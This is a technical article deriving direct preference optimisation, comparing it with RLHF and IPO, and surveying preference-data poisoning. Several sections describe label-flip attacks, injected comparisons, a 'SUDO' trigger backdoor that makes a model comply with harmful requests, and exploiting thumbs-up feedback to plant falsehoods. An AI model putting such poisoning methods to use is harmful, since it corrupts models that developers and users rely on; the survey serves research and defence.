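# Direct Preference Optimisation: Its Log-Linear Policy Form, Label Attacks and Robustness

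## Learning from pairwise preferences, and how the labels can be corrupted

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each comparison contains a prompt (the text a user might submit), two responses to it, and a label that records which response is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a more direct way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older procedure that first fits a separate model to score responses and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. Since the labels determine which response the training favours, a person who can change labels can change the resulting model. Researchers have since studied how many labels that takes and how developers can defend against it.

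A language model assigns a probability, π(y|x), to every possible response y to a prompt x. Together, these probabilities are the model's policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Preference training usually starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good example responses through supervised fine-tuning. Comparisons are attractive at that point because, as Rafailov and colleagues note, people often find it easier to judge two responses than to write an expert one.

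### From comparisons to rewards

Learning from comparisons requires some assumption about how labels relate to quality. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden numerical reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

p(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

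The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. With equal rewards, each response wins half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the gaps between rewards nor the model's predictions, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of reward. The model also allows for honest disagreement. When the gap is 1, about 27% of careful annotators will mark the lower-reward response as better without making a mistake.

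### Reward-model RLHF

The older method, reward-model RLHF, has two stages. In the first, the developer fits a reward model r_φ, a neural network with adjustable parameters φ, to a dataset D of comparisons. Let y_w be the response that the label marks as preferred and y_l the other. The loss is

L(φ) = −E over (x, y_w, y_l) in D of [ log σ( r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l) ) ],

where E denotes an average. This is the loss of an ordinary two-class classifier. If the reward model already scores the preferred response one point higher, that comparison contributes −log 0.73, or 0.31. With the label reversed, the same comparison would contribute −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training would work to shrink the gap and then to turn it round.

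The second stage trains the policy to earn a high reward without moving too far from a fixed starting model, the reference policy π_ref, which is normally the product of supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far it has moved:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

The KL divergence of the new policy from the reference policy is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new policy's probability for the response to the reference policy's. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses and the reference policy splits its probability evenly between them. A new policy that splits 90 to 10 has a KL divergence of 0.9·log 1.8 + 0.1·log 0.2, or about 0.37. Exchanging the two policies gives about 0.51, so the measure is not symmetric.

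The objective of the second stage subtracts this divergence from the reward:

maximise over π: E[ r_φ(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ),

with prompts x from the dataset and responses y from the policy itself. The number β sets the weight of the penalty, and for a given reward a larger β holds the best policy closer to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for having the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it was trained on, and a policy without the penalty can collapse onto a single high-scoring response. Developers usually solve this stage with a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which has to generate fresh responses throughout training.

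### What DPO changes, and who uses it

DPO keeps the comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model and the KL-penalised objective, but drops the separate reward model. It rewrites the first-stage loss in terms of the policy, so that one round of classifier-style training on the comparisons produces the final policy. The original version of DPO needs no generation during training. A corrupted comparison also acts directly on the policy in DPO, whereas in reward-model RLHF it must first distort the reward model, and that distortion must then survive the second stage.

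Developers who publish their training recipes currently use DPO. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, applies it between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes. For the reasoning models in that family, the institute built comparisons on 200,000 prompts, taking the preferred response from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a related model with 0.6 billion. On a development version of the smaller Olmo model, further supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone lowered the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. This result comes from one checkpoint and a subset of benchmarks, but it is relevant to label corruption because the useful signal lay in the contrast between the two responses, and a flipped label reverses that contrast.

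A Swiss public consortium led by ETH Zürich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre used DPO to train models it released in October 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes training the 70-billion-parameter model first on a fixed set of comparisons and then with online DPO, in which the current policy writes new responses during training and a second language model judges them. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained only with the online variant. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) and the report on the Arabic-centred family *Jais 2* (2026) also describe a DPO stage. Most of the theory of label attacks concerns the fixed-dataset version, usually called offline DPO, because an attacker can study a finished dataset before deciding what to alter.

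### Kinds of corruption

Some corruptions change only labels, and others add whole comparisons. The knowledge used to produce them ranges from none to the developer's reference policy and feature map. A feature map is a function ψ(x, y) that turns a prompt x and a response y into a list of numbers, which a simplified kind of policy uses to compute its probabilities.

| Corruption | What changes in the dataset | What the attacker must know |
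|---|---|---|
| Random annotation error | Some labels, by accident | There is no attacker |
| Untargeted flips | Labels of existing comparisons | Nothing, if the choice of comparisons is random; a policy trained on the clean data, if the choice is by influence |
| Targeted flips | Labels of existing comparisons, often at most K of them | All the comparisons, the feature map, the reference policy and the training settings |
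| Injected comparisons | New prompts, responses and labels | The look of the existing data, so that the additions blend in |
| Injected comparisons with a trigger | New prompts containing a chosen phrase, and their labels | That the developer will train on those prompts |

Random annotation error is the mildest case. Suppose annotators record the wrong label one time in ten, whatever the comparison. A response with a reward advantage of 1 then wins 68% of the time instead of 73%, and a reward model fitted to those labels would estimate the advantage at about 0.78. The estimate is too small, but its sign is right as long as the error rate stays below one half. Real error rates are hard to measure because error mixes with the honest disagreement the Bradley–Terry model already allows for. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *Best-of-Venom* that reward models trained on two unaltered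 public datasets agreed with the held-out labels only about 72% and 73% of the time. The shortfall presumably comes from a mix of mislabelling, divided opinion and the reward model's own errors, but the agreement rates alone don't show how much each contributes.

A label flip swaps which response in an existing comparison counts as preferred. An untargeted attacker wants to make the model worse, without steering it towards a particular policy. Flipping labels at random requires only access to the labels, but a better-informed attacker can choose which ones to flip. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) first trained a policy with DPO on clean harmlessness data. They used it to score how strongly each comparison separated its two responses, then flipped the labels with the highest scores. They also tried ranking comparisons by the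 direction of their gradients, which is the direction in which each comparison pushes the model's parameters. Both approaches require white-box access to the trained model's internals, or at least a good copy of the model. A different model may not be an adequate substitute, because the highest-scoring comparisons were specific to each of the three similarly sized models they compared (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma).

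In a targeted attack, the attacker wants training to produce a policy of their choosing. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, seek the smallest set of label flips after which the trained policy lies within a small distance ε of the target π†. A second version of the problem caps the number of flips at a budget K. The attacker can change labels but not prompts or responses, so the comparisons already in the dataset limit which targets are reachable. To plan the flips, the attacker must compute how the clean training loss behaves at the target, which requires knowing every comparison, the feature map, the reference policy, β, and the weight of an additional penalty that keeps the parameters near their starting values.

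Attacks with less exact aims take less effort. Baumgärtner and colleagues describe an earlier attack, by Wang and colleagues in 2023, that flipped selected comparisons so that the reward model would favour longer responses. An attacker with that aim can choose which comparisons to flip largely by counting words.

Data injection adds comparisons that the attacker has written. Baumgärtner and colleagues considered someone who wants a model to mention a chosen entity, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, in a chosen tone. Their attacker can contribute to the dataset and has no say in how the developer trains on it. They built the new comparisons in three ways:

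- a response praising the entity (if praise is the aim) beats a response that the original data had rejected;
- the praising response beats one that criticises the entity;
- the originally rejected response beats the critical one.

The last construction trains the policy to prefer responses that don't mention the entity over ones that mention it in the wrong tone. A language model wrote the planted responses as close variants of the originally preferred ones, which made them hard to detect from their wording. These attacks don't require access to a feature map or a reference policy, but the attacker must be able to write responses, which an attacker who only flips labels cannot do.

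The strongest version of injection adds a trigger, a phrase that the attacker puts in the planted prompts and can use again after the model's release. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) proposed an attack in which an annotator writes harmful requests ending in the word "SUDO" and marks the more harmful of two responses from the developer's model as preferred. If the attack works, the model complies with harmful requests whenever the word appears and behaves safely otherwise, so routine testing does not reveal the problem. In their experiments, Rando and Tramèr added the trigger to some prompts in an existing dataset and swapped the labels. They therefore tested label flips with edited prompts, without adding new examples to the dataset.

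### Where an attacker could get in

Rando and Tramèr consider attacks by crowd annotators. Their attack relies on the same annotator choosing the prompt and ranking the two responses, as happened in the dataset they used, published by the AI company Anthropic. They point out that a developer could give the two jobs to different people. Pathmanathan and colleagues also consider outsourced annotation a weakness, but they regard triggers as less practical than flipping labels alone, since many annotators have no control over prompts. An annotator also sees only part of the data, which is enough to flip labels at random or plant a trigger, but hardly enough for a targeted attack whose flips have to add up across the whole dataset.

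User feedback is a second route. OpenAI wrote that its GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 had introduced an additional reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company was explaining excessive flattery rather than an attack, and it did not describe the signal as DPO, but its account confirms that ordinary users' clicks have reached the training of a widely used model. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed how a user could exploit such feedback without being able to write responses. The user asks the model to flip a coin and to give one statement on heads and a false one on tails, then votes up the false statement. The coin flip makes the false statement appear often enough to receive votes, while leaving room for training to make it more likely. The simulated attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights, but the provider must train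 on the votes without filtering them out. They tested the attack with DPO and with a related method that learns from single approvals and disapprovals.

The third way labels can be corrupted is through public datasets. Collecting comparisons is expensive, and Baumgärtner and colleagues observe that developers commonly reuse published ones. One of the two datasets they poisoned, Stanford Human Preferences, takes its labels from votes on Reddit, where anyone with an account can vote. Reuse can also spread corrupted data between developers. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on a preference dataset that the Olmo team had released, so an undetected change to the published file could have affected both model families. Xu and colleagues kept only the prompts from the Olmo team's data, generated new responses with 24 models for the fixed dataset, and had a language model score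 them. This would have removed any flipped labels in the original file, but a planted prompt might have remained.

Recipes of this kind also give a dishonest annotator fewer chances to corrupt labels. In the Olmo comparisons for reasoning models, the label depends on which model wrote the response, not on a person's ranking. The attacker's best opportunity is then to alter the finished dataset, and if that dataset is public, the attacker can see every comparison available for a targeted attack. The reference policy is harder to obtain, because a developer who downloads someone else's comparisons will usually start DPO from its own fine-tuned checkpoint, which outsiders may not see until after training, if at all.

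## Deriving direct preference optimisation from the KL-regularised objective

Reward-model RLHF uses reinforcement learning to search for the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective. Rafailov and colleagues instead wrote down the exact solution and used it to remove the reward from the training loss.

### The optimal policy

Take a single prompt x and any reward function r. If the policy can behave independently on each prompt, solving the problem for one prompt solves it for all of them. Writing the KL divergence as an average over responses gives

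J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the other logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ] ).

The sum now looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in square brackets don't add up to 1. Let Z(x) be their total, and divide each of them by it to get a proper probability distribution:

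Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

In terms of π*, the objective is

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x) ).

The policy π appears only in the KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical. The best policy is therefore π*. For any other policy, the objective is lower than its maximum, β·log Z(x), by β times the policy's KL divergence from π*.

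The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. Suppose β = 1 and a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2.

| Response | π_ref | Reward r | π_ref · exp(r) | π* | log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| y₂ | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
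| y₃ | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |
| Total | 1 | | Z = 2.793 | 1 | |

The optimal policy scores log 2.793 ≈ 1.027 on the objective, and the reference policy scores 0.7. A policy that always gives y₃ gets the full reward of 2 but incurs a KL penalty of 1.609, so it scores 0.391, less than the reference policy. A smaller β lets the optimal policy move further from the reference. With β = 0.5, the probabilities of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are about 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801, while with β = 5 they are about 0.429, 0.315 and 0.256.

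Rafailov and colleagues credit this formula to work that predates DPO. The formula is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments from which a language model builds text), there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens.

### From the policy back to the reward

The step that makes DPO possible is to read the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

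r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

In the example, adding log Z = 1.027 to each entry in the last column of the table returns the rewards 0, 1 and 2. The unwieldy Z(x) is still there, but it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a comparison. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and in that difference Z(x) cancels:

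p(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( β · log( π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β · log( π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) ).

For y₃ against y₂ in the example, the difference is 0.973 − (−0.027) = 1, so people prefer y₃ 73% of the time, as the original rewards imply. Rafailov and colleagues show that the cancellation also works under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of more than two responses.

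Nobody knows π*, so the last step replaces it with a trainable policy π_θ and looks for the parameters θ that make the recorded labels most probable:

L_DPO(θ) = −E over (x, y_w, y_l) in D of [ log σ( r̂_θ(x, y_w) − r̂_θ(x, y_l) ) ], where r̂_θ(x, y) = β · log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

The quantity r̂_θ is the implicit reward. The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with r̂_θ in place of r_φ, so DPO fits a reward model whose optimal policy is already known to be π_θ.

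The loss for one comparison depends on the log-probabilities of two responses under two policies. Training normally starts with π_θ equal to π_ref, so every implicit reward is initially zero and every comparison contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default. At that setting, an implicit reward gap of 1 corresponds to a change of 10 in the log-odds between the two responses, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, this change averages only 0.05 per token over 200 tokens.

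### Which rewards a policy can represent

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences. They also have the same optimal policy, because adding f(x) to every reward multiplies each exp(r/β), and therefore Z(x), by the same factor. In the example, adding 10 to each reward raises Z from 2.793 to about 61,500 and leaves π* unchanged.

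Reward functions therefore fall into equivalence classes, and all members of a class produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every class contains exactly one reward of the form β·log(π/π_ref), provided that β is positive and π_ref gives every response positive probability. Restricting rewards to this form therefore does not make DPO less general than reward-model RLHF.

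To find it, take any reward r in the class and subtract β·log Z(x). This term depends only on the prompt, so the result stays in the class. By the inversion above, the result equals β·log(π_r/π_ref), where π_r is the optimal policy for r. To show that it is unique, suppose policies π and π′ both give rewards in the class, whose difference is f(x). Then π′(y|x) = π(y|x)·exp(f(x)/β). Both sides must sum to 1 over the responses, so exp(f(x)/β) = 1 and f(x) = 0.

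In the example, (0, 1, 2) and (10, 11, 12) belong to the same class, and the member DPO can represent is (−1.027, −0.027, 0.973). The sign of an implicit reward shows only whether the policy makes a response more or less likely than the reference policy does. The response y₂ has a slightly negative implicit reward even though it is better than y₁.

The theorem concerns what some policy could represent if every policy were available. It does not establish that the comparisons are informative enough to identify that policy, or that training finds it.

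### The gradient

Let u be the implicit reward gap, r̂_θ(x, y_w) − r̂_θ(x, y_l). The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u), and π_ref does not depend on θ, so the chain rule gives

∇L_DPO(θ) = −β · E[ σ( r̂_θ(x, y_l) − r̂_θ(x, y_w) ) · ( ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x) ) ].

Training moves against the gradient, along the difference in the second pair of brackets, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The σ factor weights this difference. The weight is 0.5 at the start of training, and it falls to 0.27 when the implicit rewards order the responses correctly with a gap of 1, and to 0.05 with a gap of 3. If they order the responses wrongly with a gap of 3, the weight is 0.95. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the language model degenerate.

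"Correctly" here means in agreement with the label. Suppose a policy has learned from other comparisons to give one response an implicit reward 3 higher than the other's, and someone has flipped the label on this pair. The flipped comparison gets a weight of 0.95, about twenty times its weight with the right label.

The loss depends only on the gap between implicit rewards, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. If the preferred response's probability drops from 0.010 to 0.008 and the rejected response's drops from 0.010 to 0.001, the gap grows by about 2.1β and the loss falls. The lost probability goes to responses outside the comparison, which may be better or worse than either.

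### Assumptions, and what fails without them

The derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reference policy gives every response positive probability, the policy class is unrestricted, and comparisons are plentiful.

The Bradley–Terry model comes first because it connects the labels to a reward. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives a case where it fails. One response, y₁, beats y₂ 99% of the time, y₂ beats y₃ 75% of the time, and y₃ beats y₁ 75% of the time. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these three comparisons ranks the responses by total wins, so it puts y₁ above y₃ even though y₃ wins 75% of the comparisons between them.

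Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and reward-model RLHF have the same optimal policy whether or not the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, as long as some finite reward function minimises the Bradley–Terry loss. When the assumption fails, both methods misrepresent people's preferences in the same way.

The positive-probability assumption allows the division by π_ref. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, any policy that can produce it incurs an infinite KL penalty. The optimal policy therefore never produces that response, however high its reward, and the log-ratio needed to recover the reward is undefined. A language model that computes its probabilities with a softmax gives every response some probability, so the assumption holds formally. But a low reference probability can still keep a better response unlikely. If the reference policy gives the better of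 two responses 10% and the worse one 90%, with a reward gap of 1 and β = 1, the optimal policy gives the better response only 23%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives in such cases. They say DPO's derivation relies on the unstated assumption that the RLHF-optimal policy prefers the better response, and that when it doesn't, DPO only improves on the reference policy without ranking the responses correctly. The algebra above doesn't need that assumption. With plentiful Bradley–Terry labels, the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap equals the true one, which gives the better response the same 23%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues accept that RLHF also produces a policy that favours the worse response.

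Their argument is better read as a warning about the shared objective. A developer who sees the DPO loss fall cannot conclude that the policy now prefers the better response. In this example, the policy would prefer it only with β below about 0.455 or a better reference policy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues propose adding constraints to the objective that favour the right order. Rafailov and colleagues had already considered the choice of reference policy. When the model that generated the comparisons was unavailable, they made a reference policy by fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

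The derivation sets π equal to π*, which assumes an unrestricted policy class. A real model has limited parameters and may not match π* on every prompt at once, so DPO and reward-model RLHF can produce policies that make different trade-offs between prompts.

Plentiful data matters because the loss constrains only the responses that the dataset compares. If the comparisons in the three-response example involve only y₁ and y₂, DPO can learn that y₂ should be 1.63 times as likely as y₁, but it learns nothing about y₃. The policies (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) and (0.038, 0.062, 0.900) then have the same loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example with infinitely many minimisers. They also show that the solution for their own loss is unique once the data cover every response the reference policy can produce.

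Some variants of DPO handle poor coverage by being pessimistic about responses with little data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes two of them: χ²PO, which changes the regularisation, and DPO combined with supervised fine-tuning. Their guarantees require the data to cover only one good policy well, not all policies. The same paper introduces PEPO, which trains several small DPO-style policies on separate parts of the dataset and combines them pessimistically. PEPO's guarantee doesn't require the developer to know the distribution that produced the data.

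### When preferences are nearly deterministic

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues raise the more serious objection that DPO's KL penalty weakens as preferences approach unanimity. Suppose everyone prefers y₁ to y₂. A Bradley–Terry probability of 1 requires an infinite reward gap, which remains infinite when divided by any finite β. The optimal policy therefore never produces y₂, no matter how large β is.

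Small samples have the same effect even when opinion is divided. If 80% of people prefer y₁, three independent annotators will all choose it 51% of the time. With one label per pair, the observed preference is always unanimous. On such a pair, the DPO loss has no minimum. It keeps falling as the implicit reward gap grows, from 0.0067 at a gap of 5 to 0.000045 at a gap of 10. The proof that DPO and RLHF agree without the Bradley–Terry model excludes this case by assuming that a minimiser exists.

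Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three possible responses and no prompt. They recorded each pair once, with y_a beating both others and y_b beating y_c, and trained a policy for 18,000 steps. For every value of β they tried, DPO converged on always giving y_a. They also report that DPO drives to zero the probability of a response that never wins. This matters more for language models, where most possible responses appear rarely, and a response that appears once and loses has no wins to offset the loss.

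They trace the trouble to how the objective values a win. They define a family of objectives,

maximise over π: E[ Ψ( p(y preferred to y′ | x) ) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the distribution μ that produced the dataset's responses, and Ψ is a non-decreasing function. If Bradley–Terry holds, choosing the log-odds function Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) gives the same optimal policy as DPO and RLHF. Under this choice, raising a win probability from 50% to 60% is worth 0.41, while raising it from 98% to 99% is worth 0.70. The value also has no upper limit, so it can overwhelm any penalty.

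Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets Ψ(q) = q. Win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so IPO's optimal policy can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most exp(1/β). It needs neither a reward model nor the Bradley–Terry assumption, and its loss on a dataset of comparisons is

L_IPO(θ) = E[ ( h_θ − 1/(2β) )² ], where h_θ = log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ).

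Since β·h_θ is the implicit reward gap, IPO trains the policy towards a gap of exactly one half on every comparison. The target is one half because each comparison enters the loss in both orders, with a target for h_θ of 1/β in one order and 0 in the other. Unlike DPO, IPO penalises gaps larger than this.

With two responses, a uniform reference policy and unanimous preference for y₁, DPO's optimum gives y₁ a probability of 1 whatever β is. IPO gives it σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.993 for β = 0.1, 0.622 for β = 1 and 0.512 for β = 10. With IPO, a developer can therefore still use β to control how far the policy moves. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) later showed an equivalence between IPO and Nash mirror descent, a method that treats preference learning as a game between policies.

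### What can be said for DPO

The objection is correct about the minimum of the loss, but developers do not train to the minimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that stopping early can limit the overfitting. Stopping early also restores some influence to β, because the penalty becomes irrelevant only as the implicit reward gap grows without limit. In the two-response example, a DPO policy with a gap of 5 gives y₁ a probability of 99% if β = 1, but only 62% if β = 10.

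Rafailov and colleagues used deterministic labels in an experiment from the original DPO work, though they did not design it to test the effect of such labels. They trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews positively, and a sentiment classifier labelled the comparisons by always preferring the response it rated more positive. They ran DPO with β between 0.05 and 5 and measured reward and KL divergence every 100 steps. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, ahead of PPO even when PPO used the classifier itself as its reward. Deterministic labels evidently did not stop DPO from producing good policies near the reference policy. However, the measurements combine different values of β with different stages of training, so the policies with low divergence may have stayed near the reference because they were measured early in training, rather than because of the KL penalty.

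RLHF with a reward model faces the same infinite rewards in principle. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it works better in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits the unanimous labels and keeps the rewards finite, so the KL penalty still has an effect. According to Yang, Zhang and colleagues, Fisch and colleagues showed that DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinity and that even preferred responses often end up with almost no probability. For this reason, Fisch and colleagues' method, in *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024), trains the policy to match the reward differences of a separate reward model. They prove that this is equivalent to optimising the usual RLHF objective if the offline data are diverse enough. The method is less simple than DPO, and its reward model must be trained on comparisons that may contain errors.

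IPO also has drawbacks. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that it sets the same target for every pair. The target gap is one half whether the preferred response is barely better or far better, which exaggerates small differences and understates large ones. IPO's solution also depends on which responses the dataset contains, because IPO values a response by its average win rate against them. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives this dependence. DPO's optimum does not have it when Bradley–Terry holds and the data cover every response.

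IPO is also not clearly safer when labels are wrong. Its target limits how far a single flipped label can eventually move the policy, but the gradient of its squared error grows in proportion to the distance from the target, whereas DPO's weight can never exceed 1. If the policy prefers the better response by an implicit reward gap of 3, a flipped label leaves IPO 3.5 away from its target, and a larger gap would produce a stronger correction in the wrong direction.

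Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' evidence for IPO comes from problems with at most four responses, and they leave tests on language models to others. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues more broadly that existing DPO-type methods do not move properly between the reference model and human preferences, and proposes another loss.

A developer can also keep the DPO loss and add a penalty that remains effective when labels are unanimous. For policies with fixed linear features, Yang, Xu and Lai add (λ/2)·‖θ − θ_ref‖², where θ_ref holds the reference policy's parameters and λ is positive. The penalty grows faster than the DPO loss can fall, so the penalised loss always has exactly one finite minimiser.

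## Log-linear policies and the effect of one flipped label

Label attacks are difficult to analyse for a neural network because the effect of changing one label depends on the current value of every parameter. Much of the theory therefore uses a simpler, log-linear policy, in which the features are fixed and training adjusts only their weights. DPO then becomes logistic regression, and flipping a label shifts the gradient by a vector that stays the same throughout training.

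### Two claims that share a name

Taking the logarithm of the formula for the optimal policy gives

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x).

One could call this relationship log-linear because a response's log-probability rises linearly with its reward. It holds for any reward function and any reference policy that gives every response positive probability, and it requires no features.

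The log-linear policy class is a stronger assumption. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, define it as the set of policies of the form

π_θ(y|x) = exp(θ·ψ(x, y)) / Σ_y′ exp(θ·ψ(x, y′)).

The feature map ψ returns d numbers, and θ contains one weight for each. The dot product θ·ψ multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. Training changes θ but never ψ, which could be the output of a text encoder with frozen weights. The definition also limits the length of every feature vector, ‖ψ(x, y)‖, to 1. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) uses the same class but drops the earlier paper's limit on the length of θ.

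The denominator sums over whole responses. An ordinary language model instead normalises its probabilities one token at a time, with a denominator that depends on the preceding tokens. Freezing all but its last layer would therefore not put it in this class.

The two claims meet when the reward and the policy use the same features. Suppose that r(x, y) = w·ψ(x, y) for some weights w, and that the reference policy belongs to the class with parameter θ_ref. Then

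π*(y|x) ∝ exp(θ_ref·ψ(x, y)) · exp(w·ψ(x, y)/β) = exp((θ_ref + w/β)·ψ(x, y)),

so the optimal policy is in the class too, with parameter θ_ref + w/β.

The earlier example had three responses with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, rewards 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1. If the responses have features (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the reference policy has θ_ref = (log 0.6, log 0.4) = (−0.511, −0.916) and the reward has w = (1, 2). Their sum, (0.489, 1.084), gives the probabilities 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 found before.

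Now suppose that each response has only one feature, with values 0, 0.5 and 1. The reward is still linear, because it is twice the feature. But for every policy in this class, the probability ratio of y₂ to y₁ must equal that of y₃ to y₂, since both are exp(θ/2). These ratios are 0.60 and 0.67 for the reference policy and 1.63 and 1.81 for the optimal policy, so neither policy is in the class. The log of the optimal policy is still linear in the reward.

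Nika et al. (2024) allow the reward and the policy to have different feature maps, possibly of different sizes, so they have to assume separately that the optimal policy is log-linear. With a reward w·φ(x, y), this assumption requires some θ for which (θ − θ_ref)·ψ(x, y) equals w·φ(x, y)/β, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

With enough features, the class can represent any policy that gives every response positive probability, as the two-feature example does for three responses. For language, this would take almost one feature per response for every prompt. A usable feature map has far fewer, so different prompts share weights. A label on one prompt can therefore change the policy's behaviour on another, which makes label flips more useful to an attacker.

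### DPO as logistic regression

For one comparison, let v = ψ(x, y_w) − ψ(x, y_l) be the feature difference. The two responses have the same prompt and hence the same denominator, which cancels:

log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x) = θ·v.

Let b = log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) be the corresponding quantity for the reference policy. The implicit reward gap is then

z(θ) = β(θ·v − b),

and the DPO loss for the comparison is ℓ(θ) = −log σ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)). This is logistic regression with inputs βv and a known offset of −βb. In their 2024 paper, Nika and colleagues print the offset without the factor β, but substitution into the DPO loss shows that the factor belongs there.

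The regression has no intercept, meaning no trainable constant added to every logit. The preferred response always comes first in v, so every example has the same outcome, "the first response wins". With an intercept, the regression could predict that outcome perfectly without using any information about the responses.

If the reference policy is in the class, then b = θ_ref·v and z = β(θ − θ_ref)·v. Substituting u = β(θ − θ_ref) turns the logit into u·v, which is also the logit for fitting a linear reward u·ψ to the same comparisons. So if ŵ is the best-fitting reward parameter, DPO's solution is θ_ref + ŵ/β. Reward-model RLHF would reach the same policy if it used the same features and solved both stages exactly. In this setting β affects only how far the fitted reward moves the policy, not the reward itself.

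### Curvature, separable data and regularisation

Differentiating the loss for one comparison gives its gradient and its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

∇ℓ(θ) = β(σ(z) − 1)v

∇²ℓ(θ) = β²σ(z)(1 − σ(z))vvᵀ.

The Hessian measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as θ moves. Along any direction a, the curvature is β²σ(z)(1 − σ(z))(a·v)², which is never negative. The loss and its sum over a dataset are therefore convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one.

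A convex loss can still be almost flat. The curvature factor σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) is 0.25 at z = 0, but falls to 0.045 at z = 3 and 0.000045 at z = 10. A comparison therefore constrains θ only weakly once the policy strongly agrees with its label. Strong disagreement gives equally little curvature, although the gradient is large. The loss is also flat in any direction perpendicular to every feature difference, because no comparison contains information about that direction.

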